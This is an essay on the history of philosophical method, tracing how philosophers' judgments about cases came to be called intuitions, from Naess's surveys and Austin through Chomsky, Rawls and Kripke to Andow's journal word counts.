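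Naess's respondents disagreed when they had to define truth, but largely agreed when they had to apply the word to a simple sentence. These results are compatible. In 1938 one person objected to the general formula "'p' is true if p" because it merely said that truth is truth. Someone who rejects the definition for that reason may still accept every instance of it, such as the one about snow.

Asay draws a related distinction between the concept of truth, which people use when they call something true, and their conceptions, or theories, of it. He thinks Naess showed that conceptions vary but went too far in inferring that people mean different things by the word. Philosophers also defend competing theories of truth, and they would not be disagreeing if each were talking about something else. Asay's argument seems right, and it also limits what we can learn about intuitions from the study,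 because Naess asked for theories, whereas the method of cases relies on verdicts about particular cases. His interviews are rare direct evidence of how people outside philosophy thought about a philosophical subject in the 1930s, and they refute many confident remarks about what ordinary people think. But they don't show whether the same people would have agreed about Smith, whose situation is much less straightforward than a snowfall or a library catalogue. Naess also didn't set out to learn whether people treated their immediate reaction to a claim as a reason to accept it, though the barrister, at least, treated his first answer as open to argument.

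Most philosophers received Naess's work badly. Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, warned him not to present it at a congress in 1937. The head of Naess's department in Oslo threatened to vote against giving him a permanent post if he published the study, and did so when Naess published it. Naess still became professor there in 1939. Nagel predicted that Naess would remain an outcast among philosophers and would have to console himself with being a "mere" scientist. Many critics accused him of "psychologism", the mistake of treating questions of logic as questions about how people happen to think. Carnap later changed his mind, and in 1955 he recommended Naess's approach to the study of meaning.

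Stephen Toulmin put the objection best in a 1956 review, where he wrote that even if 25.8% of people made two and two five, the correct sum would still be four. That is a good reply to anyone who wants to settle the nature of truth by a vote. But Naess was checking what philosophers had said about ordinary people, and a survey is an obvious way to check that. As Murphy points out, Naess used "intuition" to mean an armchair guess about what other people say or think. He did not mean a state that might be evidence about truth itself.

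### What we should say

After the Second World War, claims about everyday speech became central to the work of a group of philosophers at Oxford. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Language Philosophy* dates the Oxford movement from about 1945 to 1970 and traces its origins to Ludwig Wittgenstein's return to Cambridge in 1929. Moore's interest in common sense also influenced the movement. Ryle (1953), one of its leaders, observed that Plato had already argued from what we do and do not say, and that Aristotle often did so.

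J. L. Austin gave the best-known account of the method in his 1956 lecture *A Plea for Excuses*. He proposed that philosophers examine "what we should say when", and why, and what we should mean by it. One of his examples concerns the phrases "by mistake" and "by accident", which can look interchangeable. Austin imagines that you and I each keep a donkey in the same field. I come to dislike mine and decide to shoot it, but the donkey I aim at and kill turns out to be yours. In a second story, I aim at my own donkey, but the animals move as I fire and I kill yours. Austin asks whether, in each case, I should tell you that I shot your donkey by mistake or by accident.

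Austin was confident that a story or two would get everybody to agree that "by mistake" and "by accident" differ and to see how, though he left the answers to his readers. In the first story, I shot your donkey by mistake, because I hit the animal I aimed at but was wrong about which one it was. In the second, I shot it by accident, because I aimed at the right animal and something interfered. Someone who treats the phrases as equivalent will miss a difference between two ways an action can go wrong, and so between two excuses. Austin thought such distinctions worth recovering because generations of speakers had needed them, but he also said that ordinary language was the first word on a subject and not the last.

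This looks much like the method of cases, with a short story, a question and an answer that usually comes at once. But Austin's answer is a claim, made on behalf of all English speakers, about how they use two phrases. He isn't reporting an experience in which something seemed true. Someone who disputes the answer will discuss the donkeys and the phrases, and perhaps ask another English speaker, but has no reason to ask what went on in Austin's mind. Austin thought that people who give different answers may have imagined the situation differently, in which case more detail will help, or may be using different sets of concepts, which he considered worth investigating.

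In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein dismissed intuition as "an unnecessary shuffle". He considers someone who has to continue a series of numbers, and asks whether that person needs an intuition to do so correctly. If intuition is an inner voice, he replies, it might mislead, and the person would still have to know how to follow it.

### Mates, Cavell and the native speaker

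When philosophers appeal to what "we" say, they are also making a claim about what other people say. In December 1957, at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in Stanford, the Berkeley logician Benson Mates asked how anyone would verify such a claim. His younger colleague Stanley Cavell argued against him. Hansen recounts in *Must We Measure What We Mean?* that some of Naess's allies had attended a seminar on Austin that Mates gave that year. Mates's and Cavell's papers appeared in 1958 in *Inquiry*, a new journal that Naess had founded.

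Mates began with a disagreement between Ryle and Austin over the word "voluntary". Ryle had written that people ordinarily apply "voluntary" and "involuntary" only to actions that ought not to be done. In his view, it makes sense to ask if a boy who broke a window was responsible for it, but not to ask the same about a boy who did his homework on time. Ryle hoped to show that philosophers who ask of every action whether it was voluntary have stretched the word and so created much of the problem of free will. But Austin had remarked that we may make a gift voluntarily, and there is usually nothing wrong with making a gift. Mates asked what chance there was of agreement in a larger sample if two Oxford professors couldn't agree.

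Mates suggested two ways of finding out how people use a word. In the "extensional" method, an investigator collects cases in which people apply the word and looks for what the cases have in common. In the "intensional" method, the investigator asks people what they mean by the word and tests their answers with counterexamples until they settle on a definition. Mates warned that the two methods might give different results, as they seem to have in Naess's material on truth. He also pointed out that even if people did use "voluntary" only of bad actions, this might be because they talk more about what they disapprove of, and not because the restriction is part of the word's meaning.

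Cavell (1958), in *Must We Mean What We Say?*, replied that native speakers don't normally need evidence of what people say in their language, because they are the source of that evidence, including the data a linguist uses to compile a grammar. He wrote that if he lived in Munich and knew German only fairly well, he might have to guess at an expression or ask his landlady. In English he doesn't have to guess or search his memory, any more than he does to say when his family eats on Sundays. He accepted that speakers are sometimes unsure and should then check with somebody else, which he called "a good policy, but not a methodological necessity".

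Cavell then turned Mates's example against him. Austin had produced an instance of what we say, whereas Ryle had made a generalisation, and the instance refutes the generalisation. No poll is needed to see this. Mates had seen it himself, simply by knowing English. Cavell also thought that Ryle was nearly right. We don't ask whether just any gift was voluntary. The question arises when something is odd about it, as when a man who usually gives the neighbourhood policeman a bottle at Christmas hands him a cheque for $1,000. Ryle's mistake was to suppose that the oddity had to be a moral one. (Hansen adds that the two professors were not strictly discussing the same words, since Ryle wrote about the adjectives and Austin about the adverbs.)

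Cavell has the stronger argument on this example. One competent speaker can show that a sentence makes sense, and one such sentence is enough to refute a claim about what we never say. Claiming that we never say something, as Ryle did, is much riskier, because a speaker may fail to think of a situation in which we would say it. Cavell's replacement for Ryle's rule, that something must be odd about an action before we call it voluntary, is also a generalisation that carries this risk, and Mates's question about talk and meaning applies to it too. People might avoid calling an ordinary gift voluntary merely because the remark would be pointless, not because it would be wrong.

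Later research supports Mates's other worry, that people are unreliable reporters of their own speech. Hansen describes work by the linguist William Labov, who met Philadelphians who denied ever using "anymore" to mean "nowadays" and then used it that way. Labov also interviewed a mother and daughter in New York who insisted that they always pronounced their r's, but who regularly dropped them in a recording he played back to them. Cavell could set aside the second example, because he had never claimed that speakers have special authority about the sounds of their language. The first is harder for him, because it concerns when people use a word. Still, the Philadelphians' mistake about their own habits does not show that they would misunderstand "anymore" or misjudge Austin's donkey stories.

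Claims about "what we say" also depend on who "we" are. Speakers who know what they mean by a word can still be wrong about how many others use it the same way, and fluency won't reveal a difference between regions or social classes that they have never come across. Hamawaki (2021), in *Stanley Cavell on What We Say*, interprets Cavell's claims about what we say as attempts to find the limits of what a person can coherently think and say, not as generalisations about a group of speakers. On this reading, the problem hardly affects Cavell, and Mates was wrong to ask for a survey. But a philosopher who defends "what we say" in this way can't also cite it as information about what other people think. Naess's method of asking them had no obvious substitute for that purpose.

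## How judgments about cases came to be called intuitions, 1955 to 1980

Cavell had pointed out that linguists get their data from native speakers. In 1957, the year Cavell debated Mates, the American linguist Noam Chomsky published a book that proposed a new use for those data. Linguists who followed him called speakers' judgments about sentences "intuitions", and over the next two decades many philosophers began to use the same word for their own judgments about cases. Philosophers still disagree about whether this usage came from Chomsky.

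### Judging sentences

Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, gives two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, but any speaker of English will recognise that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky used the pair to rule out two accounts of what makes a sentence grammatical. Meaning can't explain the difference, because neither string has any. He also thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of one, had ever occurred in English conversation, so how often the words occur together can't explain it either. Yet speakers read the first aloud with the normal intonation of a sentence and the second like a list of unrelated words, and they find the first much easier to remember.

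A grammar, in Chomsky's sense, is a set of rules that produces all the grammatical sentences of a language and no others. The grammarian starts from clear cases, proposes rules and checks what they produce. For example, English speakers accept "the book seems interesting", so a beginner might propose that "seems" can come before any word ending in "-ing". But this rule also produces "the child seems sleeping", which speakers reject, so the beginner has to revise it. Where speakers were unsure, Chomsky was prepared to go by the simplest grammar that got the clear cases right. The procedure looks much like the method of cases. The sentence about the child counts against a rule as Smith's situation counts against a theory of knowledge.

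In 1957 Chomsky granted that intuition was very useful to an investigator, but wrote that the major goal of grammatical theory was to replace "this obscure reliance on intuition" with something rigorous and objective. In 1965, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, he called the speaker's linguistic intuition "the ultimate standard" for judging any grammar or experimental test. He now thought that linguists had masses of unquestionable data about speakers' intuitions, often the linguists' own, but lacked a theory to explain them. He thought more objective tests could wait and, like Cavell, saw no general need for a survey.

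In *Aspects*, Chomsky often used "linguistic intuition" to mean the speaker's tacit knowledge of the language, rather than a reaction to a sentence. He called this knowledge "competence" and distinguished it from "performance", the speech that people actually produce, with its slips and changes of plan. Speakers can't always report what they tacitly know. Few people who hear "I had a book stolen" notice that it has at least three meanings. Someone may have stolen my book, I may have hired a thief to steal one, or I may have almost got away with stealing one. Once a fuller sentence brings out each meaning, they recognise all three.

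Chomsky had himself overlooked a difference between "I persuaded John to leave" and "I expected John to leave" that becomes clear in longer sentences. If I expected a specialist to examine John, I expected John to be examined by a specialist. But persuading a specialist to examine John is not the same as persuading John to be examined by a specialist, because the person I persuade is the specialist in the first case and John in the second. A first reaction to a sentence can therefore miss something the speaker knows, and a linguist may have to draw it out with further examples. Chomsky remarked that this point was as old as Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates gets a slave boy to work out a geometry problem by asking him questions.

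### Languages and their speakers

Stich and Tobia give the usual explanation of why a speaker's judgments are evidence about grammar. Speakers have the rules of their language in their minds but cannot consciously inspect them. When a linguist asks a speaker whether a sentence is grammatical, the mental system that processes language uses those rules to reach an answer. The answer is therefore evidence about the rules, unless inattention or an overloaded memory has interfered.

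Another, simpler reason to trust speakers doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. If everyone in a village says sentences like "I might could come tomorrow" and finds nothing wrong with them, then they are grammatical in the village's dialect. Any one villager can make a mistake, but the villagers can't all be wrong about it, because the dialect is whatever they speak.

Even in linguistics, this use of intuitions has critics. According to *The empirical base of linguistics*, judgments about whether sentences are well formed have supplied most of the evidence for grammatical theories, but linguists have no systematic method of eliciting them, and many people have concluded that they are too unstable to use. In *Ignorance Radicalized*, Somodi (2009) discusses the philosopher Michael Devitt's objection to the idea that intuitions are the "voice of competence", produced by a grammar inside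 the speaker. Devitt thinks that a judgment about a sentence is a quick opinion, coloured by what the person already believes about language. He asks why, if an inner grammar produced these judgments, ordinary speakers have so few intuitions about the grammarian's technical categories. He concludes that linguists' intuitions are better evidence than ordinary speakers'. Somodi shares his doubts about the inner grammar but argues that linguists should rely on ordinary speakers instead. Devitt still agrees that a language consists of what its speakers' competence produces, so the dispute is about how well speakers' opinions reflect their own language.

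Justice doesn't depend on people in this way. If everyone in the village thinks it is just to enslave prisoners of war, it doesn't follow that it is. Knowledge seems to be similar. If all the villagers say that Smith does know about the coins, their agreement doesn't settle whether they mean something different by "know", they are wrong about Smith, or Gettier was wrong.

Stich and Tobia explain that the linguist's justification carries over fairly well to a theory of people's concept of knowledge, because having a concept tends to make a person apply it in accordance with its content. A theory of knowledge itself needs the extra premise that what seems true of a case probably is true, and nothing in linguistics supports that premise. Alvin Goldman and Joel Pust were sceptical of it because nobody had explained how intuitions could be reliably connected with facts about knowledge itself.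 Stich and Tobia also find the connection puzzling, but they don't think this is a compelling reason to reject the premise, since for most of history nobody could explain how perception worked either.

Philosophy and linguistics overlap in places. Moltmann, in *Philosophical and Linguistic Intuitions and the Core-Periphery Distinction* (2026), argues that some philosophical notions are part of speakers' knowledge of their language. English grammar, for instance, marks the difference between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. She sees no reason to separate philosophical from linguistic intuitions about such notions. But the comparison with grammar became best known in moral philosophy, most of which she thinks has little connection with language.

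### Goodman and Rawls

Chomsky drew on philosophers' practice of adjusting rules to fit judgments before philosophers borrowed anything from him. *Syntactic Structures* cites the American philosopher Nelson Goodman for the practice of starting from clear cases and using the theory to decide the doubtful ones, and Chomsky acknowledges the influence of Goodman and W. V. Quine in the preface.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference. He answered that particular inferences are justified if they follow the rules, and the rules are justified if they fit the inferences that people accept. This is circular, but Goodman thought the circle harmless because we can correct either one to fit the other. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. He wrote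 that "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either".

Goodman illustrated this in the same book with the rule that if all the observed things of some kind have had a property, the next one will have it too. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so the rule implies that the next one will be green. Goodman then defined a thing as "grue" if someone has examined it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody has examined it before that time and it is blue. If the time is midnight tonight, every emerald examined so far is grue, so the rule also implies that the first new emerald examined tomorrow will be grue, and therefore blue. Nobody is willing to accept this, so we must amend the rule to exclude properties like grue. Specifying which properties to exclude is surprisingly hard, and Goodman devoted his last chapter to the problem.

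Goodman described his data as judgments that accept or reject particular inferences. His account worked whether or not they were called intuitions, but only if people didn't accept bad inferences. In 1980 Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett objected that many people accept the gambler's fallacy, inferring, for example, that black is more likely after a run of reds on a roulette wheel. Some of them would apparently still accept this inference after reflection, along with a rule that permits it. On Goodman's account their inference would then be justified, which it surely isn't.

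John Rawls had by then developed a similar procedure for ethics, modelled on the study of inductive reasoning. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) proposed to collect the "considered judgments" of competent people about real conflicts of interest, and to look for principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same judgments. A person making a considered judgment had to know the facts, have nothing to gain from the decision and feel certain of it. The judgment also had to be "intuitive with respect to ethical principles", meaning that the person had not reached it by consciously and systematically applying such principles. Otherwise, anyone who used it to test a principle might be testing the principle against itself.

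This was six years before *Syntactic Structures*, and Rawls used "intuitive" differently from the linguists. For him, an intuitive judgment could come at the end of a long inquiry, and could even involve an everyday rule such as that one ought to keep promises. He wanted people to judge the kind of problem they had met and thought about in ordinary life, so he excluded all judgments on hypothetical cases, which would have ruled out Thomson's surgeon and her runaway trolley.

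Rawls required a competent judge to have normal intelligence, the general knowledge of an average intelligent person, a willingness to reconsider, and the ability to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He did not require philosophical training or the good education that Ross had looked for. He thought that people everywhere could have the required qualities, at least to some degree, and he rejected any view that reserved moral competence for one race, class or institution. He also required agreement among competent judges. If a third of them decided a type of case one way, a third decided it the opposite way and a third couldn't decide, none of their judgments would count. Rawls called the search for principles that fit the judgments "an empirical inquiry", and how far competent people agree is plainly an empirical question too, but he didn't survey anyone.

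In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave the procedure its present name, "reflective equilibrium". A person reaches it by revising principles and considered judgments to fit each other until they agree. Rawls noted the parallel with Goodman and added a comparison with grammar that he had not made in 1951. He suggested that describing someone's sense of justice is like describing a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical, and referred readers to *Aspects*. Grammarians had needed rules far more complicated than speakers can state, and he expected that moral philosophers would also have to go well beyond familiar maxims.

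The comparison gave Rawls a reason to consult fewer people. Linguists can learn a good deal about language in general by describing one person's sense of grammar, and Rawls thought that an account of one educated person's sense of justice would likewise be a good beginning. He declined to ask whether other people's judgments would lead to the same principles, writing that for the purposes of his book "the views of the reader and the author are the only ones that count". In 1951, by contrast, he had appealed to the judgments of a class of competent judges. A linguist can start with one speaker because that person's neighbours understand them and speak in much the same way. Nobody has comparable evidence that neighbours share a sense of justice, and judging by their political arguments, they often don't.

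Rawls did see a difference between moral theory and grammar. People who discover the principles behind their moral judgments may dislike those principles and change the judgments. He thought a theory of grammar was much less likely to change anyone's sense of what is grammatical, though he did not rule it out. Considered judgments are therefore odd data by a linguist's standards, because the people who supply them can withdraw them in light of the theory.

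Rawls's usual term in 1971 was still "considered judgments", but his critics spoke of intuitions. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare accused him of intuitionism and of subjectivism, the view that moral claims only reflect the attitudes of the person making them. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* (1976), O'Neil replied that Rawls relied not on intuitions as such but on judgments about which competent judges agree, and that everyone has to appeal to moral agreement at some point. O'Neil allowed that different societies might have conflicting sets of judgments that were equally valid, but thought this unlikely. His defence therefore depended on an expectation about what people in other societies think, the sort of claim that Naess had wanted philosophers to check.

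### Gettier and Kripke

Gettier's paper, which contains the best-known case verdicts of the decade, came out in 1963, between Chomsky's two books. It doesn't use the word "intuition", and there is no sign in it that linguistics influenced the verdicts. Gettier gave a reason for his verdict about the coins, but none in his second case. In that case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Gettier simply says that Smith does not know that the either-or claim is true.

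The American philosopher Saul Kripke used the word "intuitive" in lectures he gave at Princeton in January 1970, which appeared as a book, *Naming and Necessity*, in 1980. He was discussing whether it makes sense to say that a particular man might have had a different life, however one describes him. Suppose somebody points to Richard Nixon and says that he might have lost the election. Somebody else answers that this is true of him described as Nixon, but not described as the winner. Kripke thought that the second speaker was the one relying on a philosophical theory. He denied that the first speaker's idea meant nothing to "the ordinary man" or lacked intuitive content. Some philosophers, he said, regard a thing's having intuitive content as very inconclusive evidence for it. He considered it "very heavy evidence in favor of anything", and said he didn't really know what more conclusive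 evidence anyone could have.

Later writers often quote this remark to defend relying on intuitions about cases. In context, Kripke was discussing whether a notion makes sense to people before they have a theory, and the remark includes a claim about what ordinary people understand. That claim is very plausible for Nixon, since people say after every election that the winner could have lost. But Kripke supported it with an imagined conversation, and the ease with which people follow that conversation doesn't show what they would say about more elaborate cases. His claim about evidence is much more sweeping, and he did not explain why intuitive content should be a sign of truth, as linguists explain why intuitions are evidence about grammar. Philosophers disagree about whether his own arguments depend on this claim.

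### Explanations of the word's spread

Hintikka argued in 1999 that philosophers had been imitating Chomsky when they appealed to intuition. In a passage quoted by Andow, he claimed that before the early 1960s one could "scarcely find any overt references" to intuition in philosophy, and that after the mid-1960s it played a major role in virtually every article or book. In his view, Chomsky's success had made linguistics a model for any subject that studies the tools of human thought, though most of the philosophers who followed the model did not realise they were doing so.

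Hintikka complained that philosophers had taken over the linguists' practice without its justification. Chomsky, like Descartes, had a theory of what is innate in the mind, which helped to explain why a speaker's judgments would match the rules a grammarian was looking for. Philosophers who wrote about knowledge or justice mostly had no such theory. Hintikka also thought they had misjudged the kind of intuition they needed. A judgment that a string of words is grammatical is about that particular string, but a verdict on Smith is useful only if it holds for everyone in relevantly the same position.

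Hintikka himself proposed that consulting an intuition means applying to oneself the methods we normally use to find out what other people's concepts commit them to. On this view, a philosopher who consults an intuition about Smith is much like an interviewer who is also the only respondent. The answer may tell us something about the philosopher's own concept of knowledge, but the philosopher would have to question other people to learn whether they share it.

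The evidence for Chomsky's influence is mixed. Rawls explicitly compared moral philosophy with linguistics in 1971, and Stich and Tobia also hold that philosophers noticed the resemblance between their practice and the linguists' and took over the word. But the practice can't have come from linguistics, since Socrates was arguing from cases in the *Republic*. Hintikka's dates are also doubtful, because Cohen put the beginning of the modern usage in the later 1940s and Rawls was asking for intuitive judgments in 1951. At most, Chomsky popularized a word that some philosophers were already using and gave them a scientific precedent for arguing from cases.

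Andow collects several other explanations, some of them from Herman Cappelen, who denies that intuitions play any important part in philosophy. Philosophers might have learned from Moore to respect what people believe before they have a theory, or from the Oxford philosophers to ask what we should say, or they might have followed Rawls. Another possible source is mathematical logic, where logicians had long tried to replace vague "intuitive" notions with exact ones. In 1936, for example, Alonzo Church proposed a precise definition of what can be calculated by following fixed steps. Psychology is also a possible source, since Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied intuitive judgments of probability in the 1970s, and philosophers interested in psychology, including Stich, read their work. Cappelen himself suspects that the word was a fashion, a verbal "virus" that began to spread in the 1970s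 or early 1980s without any real change in method, though he admits that he can't say how philosophers picked it up.

These explanations imply different things about when and where the word should have spread.

| Explanation | When | Where first |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Chomsky | From the early or middle 1960s | Linguistics, then philosophy of language |
| Moore's legacy | Gradually, from early in the century | Britain; ethics and replies to scepticism |
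| "What we should say" | From about 1945, perhaps faster as that phrase went out of use | Oxford and its former students; work on language, mind and action |
| Rawls's example | After 1971 | Ethics and political philosophy |
| Informal notions in mathematics | From the 1930s | Logic, with "intuitive" more common than "an intuition" |
| Psychologists' usage | From the middle 1970s | Philosophy close to psychology, often in discussions of error |
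| Verbal fashion | From the 1970s or early 1980s | Any topic, with little change in the arguments |

More than one of these explanations may be right. An early start would fit the mathematical and Oxford explanations, and Chomsky could still be responsible for a sharp rise after 1965. Some of the influences are also hard to separate. When Chomsky described his task in 1957 as the "explication of some intuitive concept", he was writing like a logician, so a philosopher who picked up the adjective from him would have been getting it indirectly from mathematics. Dates alone also can't show whether philosophers changed their method or only their vocabulary. To find out, someone would have to compare arguments from before and after the rise, and see whether the later philosophers use the fact that something seems true as a reason, or only say "intuitively" where Gettier would have said "clearly".

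Andow points out that all seven explanations describe the spread of the word as an event within philosophy, even if its source lay in linguistics, mathematics or psychology. None of them would lead us to expect a similar rise in physics journals or popular magazines. If the word also became more common there, philosophers may to some extent have been talking more like everybody else.

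## What counts of the word show, 1800 to 2009

To test the rival explanations of the word's spread, we need to know when and where it became more common. In 2012 Andow searched JSTOR, a digital archive of academic journals, for "intuit", "intuition", "intuitions", "intuitive", "intuitively", "counter-intuitive" and "counter-intuitively". He calculated what share of each discipline's research articles in English contained at least one of these words in each decade from 1900 to 2009. An article that mentioned Kantian intuition once therefore counted the same as one that appealed to intuitions on every page.

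The table gives some of his results as percentages of articles. *Philosophical Review* (American) and *Mind* (British) are leading journals of analytic philosophy.

| Decade | Philosophy | *Philosophical Review* | *Mind* | Linguistics | Psychology | All disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 21.7 | 29.5 | 32.5 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 2.6 |
| 1910s | 29.6 | 43.7 | 37.1 | 5.1 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| 1920s | 34.5 | 40.6 | 30.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
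| 1930s | 33.5 | 44.7 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| 1940s | about 34 | 42.7 | 34.5 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 6.2 |
| 1950s | 32.7 | 31.2 | 25.9 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 1960s | 34.9 | 33.5 | 27.4 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 10.5 |
| 1970s | 44.1 | 53.6 | 36.2 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 13.1 |
| 1980s | 47.5 | 63.3 | 49.6 | 24.6 | 16.8 | 14.6 |
| 1990s | 50.5 | 73.3 | 66.5 | 32.4 | 20.4 | 16.3 |
| 2000s | 53.6 | 86.0 | 67.2 | 39.2 | 22.5 | 18.3 |

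Andow's printed figure of 4.2% for philosophy in the 1940s must be a mistake. In the same article, he gives that decade's shares for *Philosophical Review* (42.7%), *Mind* (34.5%) and all other philosophy journals (33.2%). The share for philosophy as a whole can't be lower than the lowest of these. The correct figure is probably 34.2%, and the first digit was left out.

Philosophy's share stayed at about a third from the 1920s to the 1960s and then began to climb. In *Philosophical Review* and *Mind*, the share dropped in the 1950s before rising, so the rise looks larger when measured from that decade. In *Philosophical Review*, it rose from 31.2% in the 1950s to 86% in the 2000s, but it had already reached 44.7% in the 1930s.

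Andow used odds ratios to compare philosophy with other fields. In the 2000s, 53.6% of philosophy articles contained intuition talk, so the odds were 53.6 to 46.4, or about 1.16. Outside philosophy the share was about 17.5%, so the odds were 17.5 to 82.5, or about 0.21. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.4. A philosophy article was about three times as likely as an article in another field to contain intuition talk (53.6 divided by 17.5), not 5.4 times as likely. Odds are more useful than percentages for comparing growth, because a share that is already above half cannot double.

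The odds ratio was 11.4 in the 1900s, rose to 13.1 in the 1920s, fell to 5.7 by the 1950s and has stayed close to five since. Philosophers used these words far more than other academics early in the twentieth century. The others then partly caught up, and since the 1950s philosophy as a whole has only kept pace with them. In *Philosophical Review* and *Mind*, however, the odds ratio compared with all other journals rose from 3.6 in the 1960s to 12 in the 2000s.

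### Testing the explanations

Hintikka's claim that one could scarcely find references to intuition in philosophy before the early 1960s is wrong about the word itself. About a third of philosophy articles in the 1950s used it or a related word, as did more than two fifths of the articles in *Philosophical Review* in the 1910s. But he may still be right that philosophers began to use the word in a new way. Many of the early articles could have been about Kant, or about later philosophers such as Henri Bergson and Edmund Husserl, for whom intuition was a technical term. Andow's search counts these uses together with the modern one, in which an intuition is a verdict about a case. The total share was flat before 1970, but older uses could have been declining as the modern one spread, so the counts are compatible with Cohen's view that the modern sense took hold in the later 1940s.

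If philosophers took the word from Chomsky, linguists should have taken it up first, and they did. The share of linguistics articles with intuition talk was 5.7% in the 1950s, 15.2% in the 1960s and 22.8% in the 1970s. Philosophy's share hardly changed in the 1960s and rose by nine percentage points in the 1970s, about the expected delay. However, philosophy's rise was not unusual for the time. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, the odds that an article contained intuition talk grew by a factor of about 1.6 in philosophy and 1.7 across all disciplines. The share in history rose from 12.3% to 20%, presumably not because of Chomsky. His influence is more plausible in *Philosophical Review*, where the odds grew by a factor of 2.5. In *Mind* the factor was only 1.6, and most of the increase came later. This difference fits Cohen's remark that the habit became common "at least in North America",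 though both journals published authors from both sides of the Atlantic.

The simplest form of the Oxford explanation fits the counts poorly. *Mind*, which Ryle edited from 1947 to 1971, had its lowest shares in the 1950s and 1960s, when the Oxford philosophers were most influential. Andow mentions that they may have driven out an older, rationalist way of talking about intuition. The Oxford philosophers could still have contributed to the later rise, once the phrase "what we should say" went out of use.

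Andow also thinks that Moore and early work on the foundations of mathematics came too soon to explain an upturn in the 1970s. Rawls's book came out at the right time, in 1971, but the counts don't separate ethics from the rest of philosophy. Psychology is a less promising source for that decade, because its own share fell slightly, to 12.3%, and didn't rise until the 1980s. A few philosophers may still have picked up the word from Kahneman and Tversky.

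Most of these explanations concern philosophy alone, but the share rose in other fields too. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, it rose from 10.1% to 47% in finance, from 9.5% to 30.8% in law and from 7.5% to 23.8% in music. JSTOR has few physics journals, so Andow searched some physics journals elsewhere and found a rise from 1.95% in the 1960s to 7.89% in the 2000s. The words also became more common outside universities. *TIME* magazine used them 2.62 times per million words from 1923 to 1929 and 8.4 times per million from 2000 to 2006, with ups and downs in between. In English fiction, "intuition" and "intuitive" each rose from about 1.5 to about 5 per million words between 1800 and 2000.

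The fiction figures come from Google Books. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, point out that it resembles a library with one copy of each book, so one prolific author can make a phrase look popular whether or not anybody reads the books. Even so, the rise in *TIME* suggests that ordinary readers were meeting the word more often. It was still rare, since 8.4 uses per million words is about one in every 120,000, roughly the length of a long novel.

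Andow concludes from this wider rise that causes specific to philosophy had only a minor role. That seems right for philosophy as a whole, but not for the two analytic journals. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, the odds of finding intuition talk in an article roughly doubled across all disciplines, but grew more than fivefold in *Mind* and about twelvefold in *Philosophical Review*. The general trend would explain only a small part of the growth in these journals. Something else must have changed in them, perhaps how philosophers argued, how they described their arguments, or which articles the editors chose.

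The general rise may also have different causes in different fields. Andow (2015), in *How Distinctive Is Philosophers' Intuition Talk?*, read 39 articles from linguistics, law, psychology and finance and classified every use of the words. In finance, 34% of the uses introduced something to help the reader grasp a difficult idea, as when an economist gives "the intuition" behind a result before the proof. In psychology, 81% described how people's minds work. In linguistics, 47% presented an intuition as something that a theory should explain, which is closest to the method of cases. The samples are small, and he chose articles that JSTOR ranked as most relevant to the search, but they make a single cause for the growth in every field doubtful.

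Andow has no explanation for the wider trend, but he offers some guesses to show what one might look like. Perhaps people have become readier to talk about their own reactions, or the arrival of more women in universities has changed how academics write. Academics may also now write for small groups of specialists, whom they can expect to share their reactions. If so, frequent talk of intuitions would be a sign of a narrow audience and would not indicate that people outside it would agree.

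Another possible explanation is that articles got longer. A longer article is more likely to contain a given word, even if writers use the word no more often per page. Andow had no data on length, but he thinks it can't explain everything, because articles across all disciplines would have had to become roughly seven times as long over the century. For philosophy since the 1950s, a much smaller change might be enough. In the 1950s, 67.3% of philosophy articles contained none of the words. If articles then doubled in length and the words turned up at random at the same rate per page, the chance of finding none in either half would be 0.673 × 0.673, or about 45%, so about 55% of articles would contain at least one. The actual figure for the 2000s was 53.6%. But the words cluster in articles about certain topics, so articles would have to more than double in length to produce that figure. Length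 is less likely to explain the rise in *Philosophical Review*, whose articles would have had to become at least five times as long. It can't explain the rise in *TIME* or in fiction, because those figures are rates per million words.

### "It seems that"

Ashton and Mizrahi also tried to measure whether philosophers were using intuitions as evidence, which none of these counts shows. They define an appeal to intuition as an argument that starts from "it seems to me that p" and concludes that p, so they searched philosophy publications for "seems that", "appears that" and "it seems to me that", and separately for "intuition" and related words. They took their counts from JSTOR, this time including book reviews, and collected further examples from HathiTrust, a digital library of scanned books.

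They found both kinds of expression throughout the nineteenth century. Intuition talk appeared in about 10% of the earliest publications and about 30% of the most recent. These shares are lower than Andow's, probably because reviews are short. Some early examples sound modern. In 1852 a textbook of moral science said that when we clearly see something to be moral, we feel obliged to do it, and called this "a matter of common intuition, and universal experience". The writer claimed that everyone shares the experience but didn't mention asking anyone. Other matches are less convincing, such as an 1844 use of "intellectual appearance" in a commentary on the Book of Revelation.

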